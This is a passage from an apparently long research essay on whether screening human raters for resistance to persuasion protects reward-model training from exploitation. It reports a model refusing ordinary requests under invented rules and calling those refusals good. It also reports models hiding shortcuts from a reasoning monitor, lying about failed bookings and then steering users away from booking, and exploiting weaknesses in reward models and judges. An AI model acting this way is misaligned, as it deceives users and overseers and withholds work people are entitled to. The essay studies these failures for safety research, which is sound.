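| Broad pool | 33% | 23% | <1% |
| Screened pool | 37% | 45% | 12% |
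| Screened pool, changed | 39% | 72% | >99% |

With the original screened pool, the share of correct answers rises from 33% to 45% and then falls to 12%. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall. Here, though, the reward reproduces the raters' approval perfectly, so the fall comes entirely from the raters. A developer who stopped at λ = 0.1 would find that screening had nearly doubled the share of correct answers, from 23% to 45%, and might reasonably decide to train harder.

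Such a small lead would also be hard to detect in the labels. If raters compared the two answers directly, and the reward model's scores matched their log-odds of approval, the rigorous-looking answer would win about 52% of the time. A developer would need more than 2,000 comparisons between these two kinds of answer to shrink the margin of error to the size of the lead.

More generally, let a(y) be the share of the pool that approves output y. If training could search all outputs without limit, a good one would come out on top only if

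$$\max_{\text{bad } y} a(y) \;<\; \max_{\text{good } y} a(y)$$

Screening alone can't show whether the inequality holds. A screening test estimates raters' average approval of a sample of bad outputs, while the inequality concerns the most convincing bad output that training can find. Raters' stubbornness lowers both sides of the inequality and may not change which side is larger.

### Errors that are easier to produce

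A bad output can also win because it is easier to produce. With a divergence penalty, training makes a good answer g more common than a bad answer b only if

$$r(g) - r(b) \;>\; \lambda \ln\frac{\pi_0(b)}{\pi_0(g)}$$

In the version of the screened pool where the correct answer leads by 60% to 50%, suppose the question is hard, so the starting model writes the rigorous-looking wrong answer 100 times as often as the correct one. At λ = 0.1, the wrong answer is still about 37 times as common after training. At λ = 0.01, the correct answer is about 220 times as common. More pressure helps in this case because the raters rank the answers correctly and the only obstacle is the starting model's tendency to write the wrong one.

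In practice, training may take a very long time to move a model away from common, mediocre answers. In policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models with rewards, an output's probability rises roughly in proportion to its current value multiplied by how far the output's score exceeds the average. A common, mediocre answer can therefore gain probability faster than a rare, excellent one. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall around such mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time.

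This gives screening an advantage that doesn't show up in a simple count of errors. Raters who score mediocre but tempting answers lower than they deserve can still speed up learning, and Shang and colleagues call these mistakes beneficial errors. Harsh raters might help in the same way if they are harsh on polished wrong answers and not on plain correct ones.

Wen and colleagues offer some evidence that a better signal changes what models learn. They also trained models on a more accurate reward, and those models' wrong answers misled the evaluators far less often. But skeptical raters may be harder to satisfy without being more accurate, so the result doesn't show that they would have the same effect.

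### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

A wrong answer that looks rigorous could win the screened raters' approval for several reasons, and screening addresses some of them better than others. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the link between a proxy and the goal behind it.

The mildest kind, regressional Goodhart, is regression to the mean, which also affects screening tests. If quality and random error are normally distributed with equal variance, an output two points above average in approval will typically be only one point above average in quality. Higher approval still means higher expected quality, so the harm is limited. Raters' lapses of attention cause this regression, and a developer can reduce it with more discerning raters or more judgments per output. It is also the easiest kind to correct for,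 as *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes, because a developer who knows the size of the noise can discount high scores to match.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were designed for. A screened rater is like an instrument designed for higher winds. The rater judges accurately when faced with arguments that would mislead most people, but is still untested beyond some level of sophistication. Accuracy can drop abruptly, so good results up to that point may not predict the drop.

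In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal, but intervening to raise the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Careful work tends to produce both correct answers and visible signs of care, such as citations, caveats and worked steps. A skeptic can sensibly judge quality by those signs as long as they mostly come from careful work, but they stop indicating quality once training produces them directly. Gao and colleagues describe a similar possibility for length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers take more words, but a model that learns to write at length doesn't thereby become more informative. Causal Goodhart is probably the best description of wrong answers that look rigorous. Screening does little against them unless it selects people who check the citations rather than people who are reassured by them.

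Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that has its own goals and responds to the proxy. One version is the cobra effect, named after a story in which the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and cautioned that their curves might not hold for models that could. The o3 results suggest that this caution now applies, since a model that adjusts its behavior to its beliefs about a grader has much of what deliberate manipulation requires. Such a model could look for weaknesses in whichever raters the developer chose.

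### The nearest unblocked strategy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the pattern in the toy example more generally in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. If developers add a penalty to rule out an AI system's best option, its next-best option may be the most similar behavior that doesn't trigger the penalty. For example, a system told to make people happy might give them heroin. If its developers forbid heroin, it is likely to find some other drug with much the same effect.

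This happens because X's close neighbors often share whatever made X score highly. *Nearest unblocked strategy* lists three conditions for expecting it. The system must search for whatever satisfies its criterion, there must be too many options for anyone to list all the relevant neighbors, and the system must lack a complete specification of what its developers value. Training a language model on human approval seems to meet all three. The space of possible arguments is enormous, and approval only partly specifies quality.

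Unlike a penalty, which rules out behavior the developers have already thought of, a skeptical rater can object to a trick nobody anticipated. The same entry notes that a chess program doesn't need endless patches, because the rules identify exactly which positions count as wins. Raters who could always tell good outputs from bad ones would also make patches unnecessary. The analogy between screening and penalties is therefore strongest for raters who have learned to distrust particular things, such as flattery, and weakest for raters who can work out whether an answer is true.

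*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a similar effect in training at Google. During one run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts in that reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% during the run, so the penalty had not reduced the shortcuts themselves. If those signs fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty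 caused the model to mention fewer shortcuts, although the run was small and not part of any production model's training.

This case resembles screening in that pressure against a visible form of bad behavior left a less visible form free to grow. The two differ in two ways. First, Google's penalty fell on what the model wrote in its reasoning, while a screened pool would judge the outputs themselves, and a silent shortcut could succeed without persuading anyone. Second, and more importantly, a shortcut escaped Google's penalty simply by going unmentioned, while it is disputed whether the less visible error would escape a screened pool. Skeptics might disapprove of the rigorous-looking answer nearly as much as the flattering one, in which case the first would not replace the second.

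### Which errors survive review

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make a related argument about AI systems that do research on AI safety. They claim that optimization concentrates the systems' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's future behavior. Training on human feedback makes the research look correct to reviewers because it discourages the errors they notice, but it does nothing to discourage the ones they miss.

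Training can increase the proportion of remaining errors that reviewers miss, but that alone is no argument against screening reviewers. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors, reviewers notice 80 of them, and training eliminates nine-tenths of the errors they notice and none of the others. That leaves 28 errors, of which reviewers miss 20. The proportion they miss has risen from 20% to 71%, so the system's work is much better but its remaining errors are much harder to find. If more discerning reviewers notice 90 of the original errors, 19 remain after training and 10 of those go unnoticed, half as many as with the first group.

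Screening fails only if training also creates new errors of the kind that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen, since optimization pressure might make errors harder to spot over time. They consider selecting and training judges "likely to be insufficient" because human judgment has fundamental limits. They look instead to methods that break a hard judgment into easier parts, or that train on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over. Their paper makes this case by reasoning and reports no experiment on selected reviewers. People caught the mistakes it cites from existing models, including convincing but false mathematical proofs, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. How quickly new hidden errors would replace the old ones depends on which kinds of wrong argument appeal to skeptical people and how readily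 a model can learn to write them.

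## What persuades people who are hard to persuade

People who are hard to persuade still accept some arguments. In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed a well-known theory about which ones, called the elaboration likelihood model. Elaboration is their word for the thinking a person does about a message, such as weighing its claims and looking for objections. The more people elaborate, the more they tend to respond to the arguments themselves rather than to surface cues like the speaker's credentials or charm.

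In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman had students listen to a case for making undergraduates pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some students believed their own university might introduce the exam the following year, and they responded mainly to how strong the arguments were. Others believed any change was ten years off, and they responded more to whether the source was an expert. Some people also habitually think through arguments more than others do. The need for cognition questionnaire measures this habit, and it was the best predictor of resistance in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

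Screened raters should therefore respond less to flattery and more to arguments. But researchers in this tradition usually test arguments on people, and count an argument as strong if those who think about it have mostly favorable thoughts. The theory thus predicts that careful raters will approve arguments that survive their own scrutiny, and some of those arguments will be unsound.

A simple formula, which is only an illustration, helps to show what training on such raters would favor. Let e be how much a rater elaborates, from 0 to 1, and suppose that an output's appeal is

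$$s = (1-e)\,c + e\,[\,q + (1-v)f\,]$$

Here c is the pull of its surface cues, q is its real rigor, f is the rigor it only appears to have, and v is the share of that false rigor the rater detects. Replacing raters at e = 0.2 with raters at e = 0.8 makes real rigor count 16 times as much relative to surface cues. It doesn't change the balance between real and false rigor, because e multiplies both.

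Training on raters who think hard should therefore favor both real rigor and the appearance of rigor. The mix depends on which is easier for the model to produce and on how much the raters can check. Raters' effort can raise v when the evidence is on the page, as with the steps of a calculation, but it won't help much when the evidence is a study they can't open.

### What worked on people who disagreed

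The conversations that Jones and colleagues recorded allow a partial test of the theory. The researchers used an AI model to label each conversation for 14 features, including flattery, mathematics and appeals to authority. The AI persuaders used more mathematics and appeals to authority with participants who disagreed with them, and more flattery with those who already agreed, roughly as the theory would suggest.

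Yet flattery was the technique that best predicted success with the participants who disagreed. The odds of success were 1.55 times as high when the persuader used flattery, after adjustment for the participant's confidence and whether the persuader's answer was true. At that ratio, a 60% success rate without flattery would correspond to about 70% with it. The ratio was 1.83 after further adjustment for the other features of the conversation, and 2.49 for flattery in the persuader's first message. Appeals to authority were associated with lower odds of success (a ratio of 0.56), but this association disappeared after the further adjustment. Persuaders may have cited authorities when they were already losing.

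These results are evidence against the idea that people who resist persuasion simply stop responding to flattery and start responding to argument, but they don't rule it out, because nobody assigned flattery at random. Persuaders may have flattered people who already sounded receptive, and analyzing first messages reduces this problem without removing it. Also, someone who disagrees with an answer isn't necessarily hard to persuade in general. Flattery could have persuaded only the participants who dislike mental effort, as the elaboration likelihood model would predict. Jones and colleagues measured need for cognition in three of the four experiments and have released their data, so someone could check whether flattery worked less well on people who scored high.

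By their labels, the odds that a persuader used mathematics were 0.38 times as high when it argued for a false answer as when it argued for a true one. Mathematics was therefore some evidence of a correct answer, even when the persuader was allowed to lie. Training models on raters' approval could weaken this link, as it can for other visible signs of care.

Misleading statements, which are technically true but point toward the wrong answer, were also associated with successful persuasion (odds ratio 1.51). On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered participants in 8% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40%. When arguing for a false answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 66%. Models can evidently move from flattery toward subtler deception without anyone training them on skeptics. The figures for misleading statements are rough, because the two researchers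 who labeled a sample by hand often disagreed about which statements were misleading. Their disagreement is also a bad sign for screening, since raters who can't agree on what is misleading will have trouble penalizing it.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, likewise found that appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion, both in 32 conversations of their own and in 750 from an earlier study. Neither logical nor emotional appeals had a clear effect. They also tracked participants' beliefs turn by turn and found two groups of similar size. One group barely moved, by 0.04 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other moved by 0.44. More emotional messages were associated with being in the group that moved. This is consistent with the idea that resistant people need something other than emotional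 appeals, but Moore and colleagues did not identify anything that worked on the group that barely moved.

### Persuading with facts

Much larger experiments with ordinary people suggest that information is what persuades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models arguing about 707 political issues. The researchers gave each model one of eight prompts at random. A prompt to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts to recast the issue in moral terms that suit the listener, or to first draw out the listener's experiences (deep canvassing), did worse than the plain instruction.

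Prompts that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation across prompts was 0.76, but this estimate is very uncertain because there were only eight prompts (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99).

Hackenburg and colleagues also optimized directly for persuasion. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change a person's belief. Other models then wrote at least 12 candidate replies per turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This is best-of-n sampling with human belief change as the proxy, and it applies about 1.6 nats of optimization pressure per reply. It made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and led them to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account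 for only about 0.35 points of the gain, so the reward model probably also favored replies that were persuasive for other reasons. Leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar to leave much choice.

The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using language models and professional fact-checkers. Prompts and training methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. Fairly light optimization on an unscreened audience was enough to make the appearance of rigor diverge from actual rigor.

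Training on a broad pool of raters, not just skeptics, therefore already favors a fact-heavy style. Long lists of facts may even persuade people who aren't thinking hard, because they take the quantity of evidence as a sign of its quality. A screened pool would penalize false claims if its members look them up, but would reward those claims more than ordinary people do if its members merely expect to see evidence.

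### Training persuaders on simulated resistance

Researchers studying what a model learns from training against resistant targets have mostly used other language models as the targets, because they are cheap enough to talk to thousands of times. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its training on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which the target is perfectly rational and knows the persuader's strategy. The persuader cannot lie and can only choose which information to reveal.

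Even this ideal skeptic makes false approvals. Suppose that 30% of a model's outputs are good, and that a rater approves any output that the evidence makes at least 50% likely to be good. The persuader can present the same favorable evidence with every good output and with three-sevenths of the bad ones. A rater who sees that evidence correctly concludes that the chances are even, and approves. The rater then approves 60% of outputs, half of which are bad. In general, if a share p of outputs is good and the rater demands a probability t that is higher than p, the most that selective disclosure can achieve is

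$$\text{share approved} = \frac{p}{t}$$

and a share 1 − t of the approved outputs will be bad. A rater who demands 90% certainty approves at most a third of the outputs, with one in ten of those approvals wrong. Demanding more certainty limits this technique without eliminating it. Being able to look for the missing evidence would help more, because the calculation assumes that the rater sees only what the persuader provides.

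Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to shift the stance of a target played by another language model. The reward was how much the target's stance improved from its starting position. The trained model became significantly more persuasive, comparable to much larger models, and the improvement carried over to other target models.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, gave their simulated targets specific reasons to resist. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to convince the head of critical care to give up a treatment protocol he helped pioneer. The target's instructions describe one of four types of resistance, and the persuader has to infer which one from the conversation.

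The persuader was a 4-billion-parameter model, and a larger model played the target. Most of the reward came at the end of a conversation, from +3 if the target fully accepted the proposal to −3 if it rejected it, adjusted by another model's rating of the persuader's strategy. Liu and colleagues added a smaller reward for each turn. After every reply, they put three yes-or-no questions to a copy of the target, such as whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. Averaging the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no" across the questions gives a belief score B, and the reward for turn t was

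$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

On 120 new scenarios, the trained persuader won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, up from 5.0% before training. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the models prompted without training, reached 25.8%. Training that rewarded only the final decision reached 24.2%, so even the crudest version made a large difference. The table gives the full acceptance rate for each type of resistance.

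| Type of resistance | Reason for resisting | Before training | Claude Haiku 4.5 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity threat | The position is part of the target's self-image | 5.6% | 36.1% | 63.9% |
| Entrenched belief | The target is very sure and wants evidence | 6.7% | 22.2% | 60.0% |
| Autonomy resistance | The target dislikes pressure, however good the argument | 4.5% | 18.2% | 40.9% |
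| Ambivalent avoidance | Conflicting motives keep the target from deciding | 0.0% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

Liu and colleagues then used 60 of the scenarios to test the persuader on targets played by models it had not trained against. Its acceptance rate was 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 52% for the model it had trained against. It beat every prompted persuader on all three models. However, the order of difficulty changed with the model playing the target, and the hardest category was ambivalent avoidance for the original model but identity threat for Claude Haiku 4.5. The four categories may therefore reflect how each model plays a part more than they reflect kinds of resistance in people.

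The trained persuader usually began by asking about the target's concerns, then offered concrete plans and asked for a decision. It used evidence throughout to support this approach, but did not rely mainly on a display of rigor. Liu and colleagues say the model learned this sequence without explicit instruction about the phases of a conversation. But their prompt advised every persuader to ask about concerns before arguing, and the rating of its strategy rewarded the same behavior. Training made the model far better at this approach, but the result is weaker evidence that training would discover the approach without such guidance.

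The experiment also shows that results depend heavily on what training rewards. Doubling the weight on the turn-by-turn reward cut full acceptance from 52.5% to 30.0%, even though targets reported being just as open to the proposal. Questions about the target's concerns did most to raise the belief score, while practical detail did most to secure agreement. A model trained on skeptics' approval would similarly learn what makes skeptics click "approve", which may differ from what changes their minds. The reward also didn't check whether the persuader's figures and promises were true, so the results measure persuasiveness but don't show how many acceptances were mistakes.

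### How far simulated skeptics resemble people

The main weakness of these training experiments is that the targets aren't people. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared models with people directly by giving human participants a test that OpenAI runs between models. In the test, an AI agent tries by any means to get the other party to hand over money. OpenAI reported success rates of up to 57% when the target was another model. In the human control group, which had only watched a video on the history of AI, 32.4% agreed to pay. They knew they would lose no real money, which should have made agreeing easier. The figure is imprecise because the group had only a few dozen people, but it suggests that tests between models can overstate how easily people give in.

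Part of the explanation may be that language models accept claims too readily. Moore and colleagues compared GPT-5 with a persuader that only repeated that a proposition was true or false. When a plain language model played the target, the repeated assertions shifted its belief by an average of 0.076 more than GPT-5's arguments did, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, the assertions raised its belief from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5 barely changed it.

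The researchers then built a target around a network of linked beliefs. The program splits each message into separate claims, treats each claim as evidence about a few of the beliefs, and updates their probabilities by a fixed rule. A language model then writes the target's reply. The bare assertion moved this target 0.069 less than GPT-5 did. When the researchers ranked six persuaders, the one that only repeated itself came second on the plain target and last on the belief network. Training against the plain target could therefore teach a model to assert things instead of arguing for them. A language model judged the belief network's conversations to be about as humanlike as real ones, but the network predicted changes in people's beliefs only slightly better than the plain target did.

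The targets in the experiment by Liu and colleagues were told to end a conversation when the persuader merely repeated itself, so they may be less vulnerable to bare assertion. But nobody has compared them with people. Their beliefs changed only through a language model's reading of the conversation, and there was no separate record of what would convince them.

Personas with more detailed backgrounds are much harder to persuade. In *A Thousand Faces*, Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026) wrote 1,000 personas whose views rest on particular experiences. Two people might both find camping exhausting, one because the tent leaked and the other because she had to do all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent would fix only the first problem. Persuaders succeeded between 4.9% and 48.9% of the time with these personas, compared with about 65% to 100% on three older sets of targets. A method adapted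 from Cheng and You, which adjusts its arguments to an estimate of the target's current stance, did best with these personas, whichever model played them.

The results depended heavily on which AI model played the personas and judged the outcome. The best method succeeded 48.9% of the time with GPT-5 nano in those roles and 10.0% with a Qwen model. The topics came from fact-checking material and the persuaders argued for conclusions the evidence supports, so a target that refuses nine times out of ten looks more stubborn than discerning. Zhuang and colleagues prompted their persuaders but did not train them, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning would raise these rates.

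Together, these experiments make it likely that reinforcement learning can find ways to persuade almost any fixed target, including one that resists at first. They are poor evidence about which techniques would persuade skeptical people, because what works changes from one simulated target to the next.

### Skeptical raters and ordinary users

In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to single out the gullible 2% of its simulated users. As a remedy, they tried having another language model review the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training, much like adding a skeptic to the process.

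The results were mixed. In one setting, the assistant had to book travel with a tool that always failed, which users couldn't see. Without the reviewer, the assistant learned to claim that bookings had succeeded. With the reviewer, it stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The reviewer recognized the lie but often missed this subtler tactic. Elsewhere, the reviewer caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that got through. These results are a small example of what critics of screening expect, which is that models replace the manipulation a screen catches with manipulation it misses. However, the reviewer was a 2024 model and the users were simulated.

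Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters differ from users because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its output. As a result, it gains only from techniques that work on average across the whole pool. Suppose 2% of raters reward flattery and the other 98% penalize it. If the model can't tell them apart, it gains from flattery only when each reward is more than 49 times as large as each penalty. If it can tell them apart, it can flatter only the 2% and gain from even a small reward. Removing a few gullible people from an anonymous pool would therefore change little. Removing them matters much more when the feedback comes from users, or from raters who chat with the model and so reveal what they are like.

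A pool made up only of skeptics creates a different problem, because not everyone who uses the model is a skeptic. If the raters recognize and dislike a manipulative reply, training will discourage such replies for all users, including those most at risk. But some replies may leave a skeptic indifferent and still harm a lonely or overdependent user. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, training changes how common a trait is only if the trait correlates with the reward weights. If skeptics neither reward nor penalize a warm, dependence-building tone, training on their judgments does not push the model to use that tone less than it did at the start.

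Wrong answers that persuade skeptics would probably mislead ordinary users too. The fact-heavy style that careful readers are supposed to demand was also the most persuasive with the general public. The errors that survived training would be ones that careful users also miss, so developers would hear about them later.

Screening also protects only the part of training it covers. If a developer trains on a screened pool and then adds a reward for users' thumbs-up clicks, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-4o in 2025, the model can again be rewarded for telling credulous users what they want to hear.

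## How hardened evaluators hold up under optimization, and the errors they share

No published study appears to have trained a model on the judgments of people chosen for their resistance to persuasion. Developers select raters for other qualities. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how Anthropic picked annotators in 2022 mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with a model. Anthropic did not filter them by how often they agreed, whereas an OpenAI team did that year. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alsagheer, Kamal and Kamal (2025) sorted ten people by their scores on a reasoning test and found that the high scorers gave more consistent feedback, but they did not train a model on that feedback.

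The closest evidence comes from automated evaluators. Researchers can make a reward model harder to fool, or combine several reward models, and then see what another model learns when trained against them. These experiments cost far less than experiments with people, and they test the same idea, that an evaluator with fewer weaknesses is a safer target for optimization.

### Retraining reward models on their mistakes

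Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained one language model to fool reward models and then used its successes to retrain them. The attacking model needed some way to tell a real success from an output that deserved its high score. Bukharin and colleagues used a second reward model for this. If r₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and r₂ the score from the second one, the attacker's reward was

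$$r_1(y) - k\,r_2(y) \quad \text{whenever} \quad r_1(y) > T$$

Here T is the average score of an ordinary model's outputs for the same prompt. The researchers tried values of k from 8 to 12, so a low score from the second reward model counted for much more than a high score from the first. An output below the threshold always earned less than one above it.

The attack worked on three of the best reward models then available. Four annotators compared pairs of outputs without knowing which method had produced them. They judged that the reward model had scored the worse output higher in 79% to 100% of the attacker's pairs, depending on the model. One reward model gave high scores to outputs that merely repeated the prompt. Another did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third rewarded text without punctuation.

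The researchers then added about 1,000 of these outputs to the training data, each paired with an ordinary output labeled as better. They trained a new reward model from scratch and repeated the process on it. In a simulation where another reward model defined true quality, training against the hardened reward models could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking set in, meaning that the trained model was raising its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. With real human preference data, the trained model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual. The main benefit was this longer period of useful training, since the best quality reached rose only slightly.

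After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer succeeded.

### What a failed attack leaves open

That last result shows only that one kind of search stopped finding exploitable errors in the hardened reward model. The model may still have others, and this search avoids the errors that matter most for a screened pool. Suppose two bad outputs each deserve a score of 0. One gets 2 from the reward model under attack and −1 from the second reward model. With k = 10, the attacker's reward is 2 − 10 × (−1) = 12. The other output gets 3 from both reward models, so the attacker's reward is 3 − 10 × 3 = −27. Training therefore teaches the attacker to avoid outputs that both reward models overrate. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss outputs that all the reward models overrate.

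The attacker's examples also lacked variety, which Bukharin and colleagues give as the reason that adding many more than 1,000 of them made the final results worse. A reward model trained on many versions of one trick may learn little about other tricks.

The amount of searching also matters. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edited responses that people had rejected, trying to make a reward model score them above the preferred response. The search ran for up to 512 steps, testing up to 256 edited versions at each step and keeping the most promising. The table compares an ordinary reward model with one they hardened by combining four kinds of adversarial training. The averages count a failed attack as 512 steps.

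| Kind of edit | Success, ordinary | Success, hardened | Average steps, ordinary | Average steps, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled characters and words | 93% | 63% | 98 | 276 |
| Swaps guided by the reward model's internal gradients | 95% | 65% | 94 | 272 |
| Swaps that fit the surrounding text | 99% | 97% | 49 | 83 |

Hardening slowed all three kinds of attack, but it helped least against the third, which still succeeded almost every time. In that attack, another language model proposed replacement words that suited the context, and the results read much more like normal writing than the nonsense the other two tended to produce.

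A developer who tested less could easily have missed this. In a separate check on a search-engine model, Tamber and colleagues found that an attack with one-sixteenth of the budget made hardening look much more effective than the full attack did. A screening test for people has the same problem, because twelve conversations with a misleading advisor explore far less than training, which can try thousands of outputs.

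Protection against one kind of attack also did not consistently extend to others. Training a reward model to resist word swaps did not reliably stop it from rewarding irrelevant sentences inserted into a response. But Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found that a detector trained to recognize exploitative outputs in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. The detector works from the reward model's internal representations, which have no accessible counterpart in a human rater. The researchers also found that a model trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic, though nothing in its training directly rewarded sycophancy.

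The results for training were more encouraging. When Tamber and colleagues trained language models against the hardened reward models, the language models strayed less from their starting point. In one comparison, an automated judge preferred the outputs of a model trained this way 46% of the time and those of a model trained with the ordinary reward model 40% of the time, and the rest were ties. The most strongly hardened reward model produced better language models than the ordinary one, even though it was slightly worse at predicting people's preferences on held-out examples. This gives some support for screening, because a pool of raters that is harder to exploit could be a better source of training signal even if its members judge everyday outputs a little less accurately.

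### Judges that reason and the weaknesses they inherit

Automated judges that reason before giving a score are perhaps the closest machine equivalent to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared them with judges that score immediately. The researchers treated one large language model's verdicts as the gold standard, trained smaller judges to imitate those verdicts, and then trained other models to get high scores from the smaller judges.

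The gold-standard judge's scores eventually fell, as usual, in training against judges that scored immediately, but kept rising when the judges had learned to imitate the large model's reasoning. Someone looking only at these scores would have concluded that the problem was solved.

But when the researchers read the outputs of one of the best-scoring models, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked. It refused requests, cited invented rules against them, and claimed that its refusals were good responses. The gold-standard judge approved of these responses even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The same trick also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, when it was the judge on a public benchmark.

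The smaller judges had apparently learned the large judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a strategy that fooled the smaller judges also fooled the large one. A developer could run into the same problem with people by training an AI against one screened group of raters and then checking the result with a second group chosen by the same test. The second group would catch errors peculiar to the first, but both groups might approve the same misleading outputs.

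### Listening to the harshest evaluator

A developer can combine several evaluators and use the least favorable verdict instead of hardening a single evaluator. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used the lowest of their five scores. Of the machine experiments, this is the closest to listening only to the harshest rater. It prevents overoptimization as long as at least one of the models does not overrate the output.

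In best-of-n searches with up to 12,500 candidates, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization when they used the lowest of five reward models' scores, even after deliberately mislabeling a quarter of the training comparisons. With the same mislabeling, using the average score did lead to overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score reduced the problem, and adding a small divergence penalty removed it. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably hurt performance. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger reward model as a proxy for true quality.

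Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. Ensembles of five reward models still helped, especially when the models were pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text). On a summarization task, outputs chosen by the average score of five such models beat the original model's outputs 90% of the time, compared with 85% for a typical single reward model. Ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and differed only in the later stage reached 87%. Using the lowest score generally worked worse than the other ways of combining scores.

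The ensembles failed where all five reward models made the same mistake. If all five overrate lists, for example, even the lowest of their scores is too high. A model trained to be helpful began writing about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were. Summaries roughly doubled in length when the training data slightly favored longer ones. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

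Taking the lowest score has an additional problem with human raters, because the harshest rater may just be stubborn. The members of these ensembles came from the same training process and differed mainly by chance, so none was likely to be consistently much stricter than the rest, but a human rater can be. If one person scores every output lower than anyone else does, the developer is in effect training on that person's scores alone. Adjusting for each rater's average score would reduce this problem.

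### What carries over to people

The specific tricks that fool automated evaluators mostly do not fool people. Human annotators recognized the outputs that fooled Bukharin's reward models as bad, which is how the researchers knew that the attack had worked. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed because an automated judge rewarded answers consisting of little more than an opening phrase, such as "Thought process:". A person paying any attention would reject such an answer. Experiments with automated evaluators therefore probably exaggerate how quickly a search would find an output that a careful person approves by mistake.

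RLHF usually optimizes against a reward model, not against the raters. Even if a screened pool gives excellent labels, the reward model might still give a high score to gibberish that none of the raters has seen. A developer may need both screening and hardening, because screening reduces the raters' mistakes and hardening brings the reward model closer to the raters' judgments.

Adversarial training also changes how an evaluator judges by training it on its own mistakes, whereas screening selects from people as they are. A closer human parallel would be to show raters the misleading outputs they had approved and explain what was wrong. This would require someone who knows which approvals were mistakes. Raters might learn a general lesson from a few such examples, which reward models often fail to do, or they might just become suspicious of everything.

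Other findings seem likely to apply to people because they don't depend on how the evaluator works. A longer search can find what a short test misses, and greater ability doesn't guarantee greater resistance. Tamber and colleagues tested three sizes of a very accurate reward model that had not gone through adversarial training, and inserted sentences fooled the larger ones more often. Perhaps the most relevant finding for screening is that no method of combining verdicts can remove an error that every evaluator makes.

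### How shared error survives averaging

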